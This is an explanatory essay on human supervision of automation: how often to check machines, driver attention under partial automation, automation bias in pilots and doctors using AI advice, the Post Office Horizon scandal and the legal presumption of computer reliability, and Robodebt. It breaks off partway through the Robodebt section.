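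Many faults persist until someone finds them, and then the question is how often to look. Suppose faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, each does damage D per hour until someone notices, and the operator makes a check costing c every T hours. A fault lasts on average for half the interval between checks, so if faults are rare

cost per hour = c/T + λDT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/λD). With c = 1, λ = 1/1,000 and D = 500, the best interval is two hours. An operator who follows that schedule exactly will still leave a fault unnoticed for an hour on average.

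If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes only ten times longer, or 20 hours in this example, because it grows with the square root of reliability. Checking should therefore decrease as machines improve, but more slowly than failures do. Someone who responded by checking a hundredth as often would be complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, worked out the best checking strategy for a multi-task flight simulation in which one task was automated. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This result is specific to their model, since in the simple sums above a less reliable machine should always be checked more often. They then applied the model to results from earlier experiments and found that people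 with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas one would expect it to get worse if growing confidence in the machine had caused the poor monitoring.

This objection weakens the usual reading of the 1993 experiment but doesn't overturn it, because the participants with steady automation still fell short of the best strategy. It also leaves open whose interests should determine how often to check. Each check takes effort and leaves the operator less time for other work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. But passengers bear the consequences of a missed failure, so a rate of checking that is sensible for a busy signaller can be far too low for the people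 on the train.

### Where drivers look

To find out whether people check too little, researchers have to measure the checking as well as the misses. Eye-tracking cameras make this possible, and much of the recent work concerns partially automated cars, which steer and control their own speed but need the driver to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. About half of the studies were done on real roads and half in simulators. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on.

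The individual studies were less consistent. In one, 30 drivers spent more time with their eyes off the road when the automation was on. In another, with ten drivers, the average time did not change, but the longest looks away from the road happened with the automation on. Overall, mental workload was no lower than in manual driving, perhaps because drivers fill the freed capacity with other activities or because supervising a car is about as demanding as driving it.

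To find out whether drivers look away at once or only after they come to trust the car, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has studied them for a month at a time. One early trial tested Volvo's Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a month's use more than doubled the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged. By then drivers were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The second figure is larger but a weaker measure of whether drivers were monitoring the car, since they can watch the road with no hands on the wheel.

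*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups who used Pilot Assist for four weeks. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the trial. The third was distracted from the beginning, for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Confidence that builds slowly can explain the behavior of the first two groups but not the third, whose members seem to have decided early that the car could manage.

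All these comparisons use manual driving as the standard, which is doubtful because a person who is steering has to look at the road almost continuously, and a supervisor might need to look somewhat less. Still, these systems have trouble with many common features of roads, and missing a failure can kill someone. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking away. When failures are that frequent and that dangerous, it is hard to believe that supervisors should be distracted anywhere near 30% of the time.

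Office workers who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may now be in a similar position. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary by a software engineer, applies Bainbridge's paper to companies where agents do the work and a person monitors it. The argument about skills carries over easily, because people who stop writing code or contracts will get worse at judging them. The driving results carry over less well. A driver can check the road with a glance, while checking an agent's work may mean reading hundreds of pages. But the supervisor can read those pages later, and often before anyone acts on them. The commentary argues by analogy, and measurements of how often people check their agents' work would be better evidence.

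### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If people stop watching machines that do a lot for them, a machine that does more should leave them worse off when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Supporters of the idea measure the degree of automation by what the machine does. In Wickens's example, an aid for avoiding collisions between aircraft shows the pilot all nearby traffic at the lowest degree. At higher degrees, it shows only the most threatening aircraft, suggests a choice of maneuvers, or orders the pilot to climb or descend, as TCAS does.

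Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree rose, performance improved while the machine was working and got worse when people had to take over from it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the average correlations were 0.51 and −0.34. Performance after a takeover suffered most when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing the action, though only a handful of the experiments provide evidence on this.

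In one of the experiments, participants moved a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some did so manually, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After hours of practice, they completed six trials in which the system had no faults. On the seventh, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, so that the line led into a table, and disabled the warning that the arm was close to an obstacle. Participants with the autopilot had performed best in the earlier trials but performed worst in this one. The guidance line had also helped in the earlier trials, but it did little harm when it was wrong, presumably because the people using it still had to move the arm themselves and so kept looking at where it was going.

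Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that results like these apply to professionals doing complex work. They had licensed nuclear power crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on). Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. They had gone further in an earlier exchange, arguing that experiments cannot be used to predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they said differ in kind from simple ones.

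In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply that the nuclear study did not test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. In the study a valve in the plant failed, while the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The objection seems decisive, because it is no surprise that crews with a working computer coped well with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues add that the study measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the crews' own ratings of feeling out of touch did rise with the degree of automation.

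So the nuclear study does not refute the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning were right that the evidence for it was thin. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Most of its participants were students, and results from students who have used a simulated autopilot for an afternoon may not tell us much about a signaller with 20 years in the job.

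### What gets people to look again

Wickens's NASA talk also describes experiments in Singapore with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. A computer aid advised them on how to keep aircraft apart. After several rounds of perfect advice, it recommended a maneuver that would have put an aircraft in the path of a third aircraft. The participants' radar showed the aircraft from above, so they could not see heights at a glance. They did much worse at this first failure than when the aid was right. Half of them had a second display that showed the aircraft in profile. This group's performance dropped far less, and they also did slightly better in ordinary traffic.

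The extra display made the advice easy to check, and the calculations above suggest that people should check more when checking is easier. Such a display may be the most promising remedy, because it requires no extra willpower and keeps the full benefit of the automation. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, which would also test failures of simpler aids, has not yet been done.

Carmakers have mostly tried reminders. Some cars use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, and sound an alert if not. When IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems in 2024, none met all its requirements for monitoring the driver, according to *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. BMW's system did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no such camera. IIHS also helped with a study that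 counted the reminders and warnings set off over a month by 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. The study concluded that drivers quickly learn to get around such safeguards. Drivers respond to a reminder by doing whatever stops it, which may not require watching the road, just as Bainbridge's operators wrote down readings without noticing them.

Another approach is shared control, in which the person and the machine can each steer or brake. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used these systems, which found sizable differences between the two designs. The lead researcher, Alexandra Mueller, suggested that drivers may be reluctant to step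 in if they have to switch the system back on every time. But the survey relies on owners' own accounts, and Ford buyers may differ from Tesla buyers.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. This differs from the simple practice that Parasuraman and Manzey found useless against complacency. Running the plant by hand preserves the skill needed to take over, though it may not make the operator look at the machine more often. Bainbridge rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

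She also wanted machine failures to be obvious. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. The operator then has to take over a plant that is already out of control. The software fault at Milton Keynes was obvious only because the driver could see the train ahead.

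## Following a machine that is wrong: automation bias

A signaller who is looking elsewhere can miss a machine's failure without believing the machine. But people also follow a machine when the evidence that it is wrong is in plain view. In a 1998 study of pilots of highly computerized aircraft, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term automation bias for the mistakes people make when they rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence themselves.

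These mistakes are of two kinds. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a signaller might fail to notice a train moving past a red signal on the track diagram because the alarm that should have sounded stayed silent. In a commission error, the operator follows the machine's wrong advice although contrary evidence was available. For example, a signaller might send a train down a line that the software shows as clear, minutes after a driver telephoned to report a breakdown there.

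Omission errors often result from complacency, since someone who rarely checks a machine will miss the problems it fails to detect. Commission errors fit the reliance claim more closely, because the person accepts a specific statement from a computer over other evidence.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

To find out whether an aid causes errors, researchers need to compare people who have it with people doing the same task without it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such an experiment in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. In all, 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone.

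Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions for six others.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
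| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid rejected all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The magazine Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design, but did not mention that the students with the aid did better overall. The aid prevented about 11 errors per person at the 88 ordinary events and added about six at the other 12.

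When asked afterward, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% on average, but it was really 94%, so they were not following it because they thought it was nearly perfect. In Lee and See's terms, they distrusted the aid, yet they relied on it when they should not have. Perhaps pressing the button it recommended was easier than looking at the gauge.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system displayed a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterward that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

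The evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from making pilots accountable for their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the experimenters could not assign that feeling at random, and it may be more common among careful pilots. In a separate experiment, Skitka's group found that making people accountable for their performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

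Some of the pilots "remembered" signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. So after a real accident, an operator's honest account may be poor evidence of what they checked.

### Counting overturned judgments in medicine

Medical researchers often measure automation bias by counting negative consultations, cases in which a doctor changed a correct judgment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. This requires the doctor to judge each case twice, first without the advice and then with it.

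Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this measure with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (7%) were negative consultations. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6–11%.

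In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed a wrong first estimate. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it also reduced the average error of the estimates from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Both can be true because an estimate can move closer to the true figure and still cross to the wrong side of the cutoff. If the true figure is 24%, for example, an expert who moves from 15% to 26% is closer to it but now counts as wrong.

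The 7% may understate how easily wrong advice sways experts, because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. It may also overstate the AI's influence. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group in the study judged the images twice without help, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI.

The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points against 19.4). The experts also moved further toward the AI's predictions overall when under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

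### Doctors and language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which had no errors for half the doctors. For the other half, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician.

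Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the difference in those cases was over 20 percentage points. But because the comparison group had correct advice in those cases, some of the gap reflects help that the other group didn't get. The trial therefore can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with no advice.

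In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the answer of a language model that searches medical texts and cites them. They judged whether the citations supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

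Doctors gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they were right at first and the model was wrong. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases in which they thought a citation supported the model, but in only two of the other 25. This looks like a strong effect of citations, though the numbers are small. Doctors who already find the model's answer convincing may also be readier to see support for it in a source. A doctor who is persuaded by reading a source is weighing evidence, even if badly, so some of these mistakes may not be automation bias in the strict sense.

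The published counts imply that the other six abandoned answers came from cases that the model also got right. Deference to the model can't explain those changes, which were probably slips or second thoughts. If we simply counted right answers changed to wrong ones, we would mistakenly attribute these six to the model.

### New errors and avoided errors

A count of overturned judgments measures an aid's harm but not its benefit, and the two can differ. For example, suppose a person working alone errs in 200 of 1,000 cases, an aid errs in 100, and the errors are independent.

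| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Someone who always follows the aid avoids 180 of the 200 errors they would have made alone but makes 80 new ones, for a total of 100. By the medical measure, this person has an automation bias rate of 8%, slightly higher than the pathologists'. Someone who always ignores the aid has a rate of zero but makes all 200 errors.

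In practice, people and machines tend to make errors on the same cases. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the model was wrong on about 9% of the questions that doctors had first answered correctly and about 20% of those they had first answered incorrectly. If more errors overlap in the example, new and avoided errors fall by the same number, and someone who always follows the aid still makes 100 errors.

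Ideally, a person would follow the aid only when it is right, but trying to do so can backfire. When the doctors in Chanda's study had been wrong and the advice was right, they accepted it in 64% of cases; when they had been right and the advice was wrong, they gave in to it in 35%. At those rates, the person in the example would avoid about 116 errors and make about 28 new ones. That leaves 112 errors, more than if the person had always followed the aid.

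Something similar happened in the study itself, where doctors rejected advice that would have corrected them in 61 cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in only 17. The counts imply that the model was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by copying it. Doctors may have failed to use good advice in other trials too. *AI Consilium* (2026), which introduces a test of medical language models, summarizes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 did well at diagnosis on its own, but doctors with access to it did not do significantly better than doctors with conventional resources.

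An aid can be worth having even if it causes a large share of the mistakes its users still make. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their errors by more than two-thirds. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

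This arithmetic favors always following the aid only if it is more accurate than the person and all errors are equally bad. On a railway they aren't, because software that wrongly shows a line as occupied delays a train, while software that wrongly shows it as empty can kill people. The arithmetic also leaves out who is harmed, since the 80 new errors and the 180 avoided ones affect different people.

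### When correcting the machine takes effort

If people follow machines partly to save themselves work, they should correct a machine less often when correcting it takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes an experiment with 2,784 people that tested this. Participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. On each screen they saw a table and a figure "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The experimenters had planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

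Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. But the extra effort also led them to reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that included age, attitudes and other factors.

This reluctance may have little to do with AI. Beck and colleagues point out that survey respondents also tend to choose whichever answer spares them a follow-up question. The experiment had no group that checked the same figures without an AI label, so it can't show whether people would have objected more readily to a human clerk.

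Other results from the experiment suggest that faith in AI plays some part. Just under half of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with a more favorable view of it missed more errors. Many people also missed errors because they didn't understand the task. Participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference.

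### Would people follow a human adviser just as far?

The studies of cockpits and hospitals show that people follow wrong advice from machines, but they do not show that people would check a person's advice more carefully.

The abstract of *Automation* calls automation bias "something unique to automated decision making contexts". The experiment doesn't support this, because the students without the aid had no adviser. A human assistant who called out the gauge readings and occasionally got one wrong might have caused as many errors.

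People quite likely follow other people's mistakes in the same way, since some of the explanations Skitka's group offered for automation bias come from research on human groups. People who share a task tend to put in less effort, even when the task is cheering and clapping, and they feel less responsible for the result. The group also suggested that people treat computers as authority figures, but a junior doctor may defer to a senior surgeon for the same reason.

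Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people may adopt a computer's advice more readily than a person's, because the pathologists in their study moved about halfway toward the AI's prediction on average, further than people usually move toward advice. But this compares different people doing different tasks, and moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is as accurate as the person being advised.

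Kahn and colleagues' experiment on aircraft identification included human advisers, and labelling the adviser as human or AI made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers. But they counted how often people followed wrong advice only when it came from the AI. The same count for the human analyst is needed to tell whether people follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a machine. Jones and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with human advisers can't settle this question, because GPT-5 wrote much longer messages.

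A better test would give people the same wrong advice from a machine and from a person with the same record of accuracy, and let them check the advice in both cases. None of the medical trials described above included a human adviser for comparison. Until someone runs such a test on pilots, doctors or signallers, the evidence for automation bias mostly shows that people defer to advisers who are usually right.

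### What reduces the bias

People are often advised to decide before they see the machine's advice, so that they will notice when it disagrees and have reasons to set against it. But Chanda's doctors decided first and still gave up right answers, as did the pathologists. *AI Consilium* summarizes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so deciding first seems to preserve the benefit of the aid. To show that it also prevents harm, researchers would have to count how many right answers doctors lose to wrong advice under each arrangement. Deciding first would also do little for a signaller whose alarm fails to sound, because there is no advice to wait for.

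Explanations do not reliably prevent automation bias. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. The format may matter, since radiologists in one experiment relied on a language model more appropriately when they could read its step-by-step reasoning than when they saw a list of possible diagnoses. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score helped. Telling users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

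Training alone may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all taken the course on AI and still did worse with flawed advice, though without untrained doctors for comparison, we can't tell whether the course helped. Adding a second person may not be enough either. Skitka's group found that crews of two were no better than people working alone at catching what the aid had missed.

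A warning about the specific case has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

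The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors may have learned to follow the traffic light instead of checking the advice themselves. That would still be an improvement as long as the models make different mistakes. If they share a mistake, doctors will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could make them less likely to question it.

Making people more suspicious of machines in general would be risky too, because they might reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

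Beck and colleagues suggest having some people judge whether the machine is wrong and others make the corrections, so that objecting doesn't create extra work for the objector. On a railway, a signaller who doubted the screen could stop the train and leave someone else to find the fault.

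## When courts and public bodies presume the computer is right

The pilots and doctors in these experiments could reject a machine's advice if they doubted it. An institution can remove that choice by requiring people to accept the computer's record. Whatever they think of the software, a clerk then has to collect any debt that appears on the screen, and a court has to treat the printout as accurate unless someone produces a reason not to. Britain's Post Office and Australia's welfare agency both pursued people for years over debts that existed only in a computer's calculations.

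### How Horizon created debts

Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed shopkeepers, run most of Britain's post offices. From 1999, after trials in some branches, the Post Office replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a computer system from a company that Fujitsu owned. Horizon recorded each branch's sales, payments and deliveries of cash, and from these it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted what was really there, and the difference was the result that mattered:

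shortfall = holdings calculated by Horizon − holdings counted in the branch

A £5,000 shortfall meant that a branch had counted £5,000 less than the Post Office's Horizon system calculated it should hold. The shortfall would be the same whether someone had stolen the money, a clerk had typed a wrong figure, or Horizon had miscalculated.

One fault came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. After a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen failed to clear, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. Horizon counted it four times, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000.

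Sub-postmasters could telephone a helpline about a shortfall, but they could not mark it as disputed in Horizon. Their contracts made them liable for losses due to carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office expected them to repay any shortfall the system showed. Some signed off accounts they knew did not match the cash because they couldn't open the next day otherwise. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting. Many pleaded guilty to that charge to avoid a theft charge, so no court examined the software in their cases.

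About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, which summarizes the first volume of a public inquiry's report. Thousands more paid supposed debts without going to court. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's chair put compensation at over £1.2 billion, paid to 9,100 people.

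The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, using the right of anyone in England and Wales to start a private prosecution. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor at once, and it controlled access to the records that might have cleared the accused.

### What the Post Office knew

Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reports that Williams was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Documents that emerged in litigation show that some of them did know. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that had put dozens of branches' accounts out of balance. Their notes record a worry that branches would use the fault to blame Horizon for other discrepancies if it became widely known, and that it might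 affect ongoing court cases. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to people appealing against their convictions until 2020.

In December 2019, in a civil case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The court also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent over £100 million of public money defending its position (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

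In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in one judgment, holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions an abuse of the courts. Other appeals went slowly, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute, without requiring anyone to appeal. In effect, Parliament reversed the presumption that Horizon was right, and accepted that a few guilty people would benefit.

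One Northumberland postmistress, prosecuted in 1998, did not receive the letter overturning her conviction until February 2026. By then, Beamish said, she had spent nearly 30 years in a village where people thought of her as the woman who stole from the Post Office. The statute also left out about 100 sub-postmasters whom the benefits department had prosecuted with the Post Office's help. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* described the department's reviews of those cases as still dragging on.

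In the Horizon cases, the courts held users responsible for the computer's output, whereas Weizenbaum had feared that nobody would be. The people who ran the system have so far faced fewer consequences. Police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### The presumption that a computer was working

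A change in English law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's record in a criminal case to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any malfunction had not affected the record. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended in 1997 that the section be repealed without replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 the courts applied a common law presumption (one developed by judges, not set by statute) that a computer was operating correctly at the time in question. The ministry summarises this as "the computer is always right"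 unless someone can show that it is not.

The accused can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. In theory this demands very little of the accused, but a sub-postmaster who saw only a final figure could not find out why it was wrong, and the error logs that might have explained it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the March 2026 debate how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them.

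Some judges seem to have gone further than the law required. In Parallel Parliament, Beamish described the case of June Tooby, a County Durham postmistress who defended herself in court over accounts kept on Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran from floppy disks. Beamish said that she told the judge the computer was wrong and explained why, but the judge dismissed the idea out of hand.

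In 1997, the Law Commission relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by bad data that a person has entered. Horizon's errors produced shortfalls that everyone could see, but nobody in the branch could see that the computer had caused them. Such an error looks like a person's dishonesty, especially to people who trust the software.

### Why keep it?

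Computer records now appear in almost every criminal case. Two ministers from different governments, Viscount Camrose in April 2024 and Baroness Jones in December 2024, refused to change the presumption, saying this would delay prosecutions. The Ministry of Justice points out that section 69, if revived today, could cover text messages, emails and social media posts as well as accounting software. Huge numbers of driving cases depend on a machine's reading. If the prosecution had to prove that every device was reliable, a guilty driver could delay a case just by refusing to accept that the camera worked.

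Section 69 was also a weak protection while it lasted. In *R v Shephard*, in the early 1990s, the House of Lords allowed a store detective who was no computer expert to vouch for a shop's computerized tills. The Post Office obtained Capture convictions in the 1990s while the section was still in force. The miscarriages may also have come less from the presumption than from failures to question and disclose evidence. The Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment gives this some support, since it quashed the convictions over those failures. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a prosecutor who can presume that the software worked has less reason to look for its faults than one who has to prove it.

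Most computer records are sound, but a disputed record is more likely to be wrong than a typical one. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year. The software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and someone steals a large sum in another one in 1,000. The software is then correct for about 99.9% of accounts. But of the 240 large shortfalls a year, 120 are false, so a court that convicted on the shortfall alone would be wrong half the time. The error rate is much higher in these cases because prosecutors choose accounts that show something wrong, and those include the accounts with software errors.

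The cost of proving computer records is a good reason not to examine every one, but a much weaker reason to refuse to examine the few on which a conviction depends, especially if the accused has consistently given another explanation.

### Reform by 2026

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program, and to leave out evidence that a device merely captures or records. It put breathalyser readouts in the second group, but a breathalyser also calculates its result, so the two groups are hard to separate.

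In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back the test in section 69, and in March she offered a narrower version. The March text, which appears on Parallel Parliament, would remove the presumption and let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers most of the objection about cost, because undisputed text messages and photographs would be admitted as before, but not all of it, since lawyers would argue over which challenges were reasonable.

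Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and another long-standing campaigner, cited a letter in which the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, compared the rules in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before a court relies on its output. Arbuthnot said these requirements had not stopped either country's criminal courts from working. But Levitt preferred to act through the rules of court procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

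The rules now in preparation are more modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the judges and lawyers who write them, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes*. It approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. According to the meeting's agenda, the rules are meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions. One of these, in the Criminal Justice Act 2003, requires proof that the information a person fed into a machine was accurate. That helps if a clerk typed the wrong amount, but it would not have helped at Dalmellington, where the £8,000 was correct and the software multiplied it.

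Even these drafts had not become law when the next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, came into force in October. Those amendments do not change the presumption or the part of the rules on hearsay, where the drafts belong. Arbuthnot had said in March that the minister's approach would keep the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable when people know that it often isn't.

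### Robodebt

In Australia, an agency put the burden of disproving a computer's finding on the public without any such presumption in the law of evidence. The scheme that became known as Robodebt began in 2015 and looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while claiming welfare benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only a figure for the year. The software therefore spread that figure evenly:

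assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The formula spreads the annual total of A$26,000 evenly, assigning A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits, and to owe money back.

The average is accurate for someone who earns a steady wage all year. But people who claim benefits often have irregular work, so the agency was applying the formula to the people for whom it was most likely to be wrong. Officials had previously checked such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to recipients and left them to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. If they couldn't, or never received the letter, the agency used the average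 to calculate a debt. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

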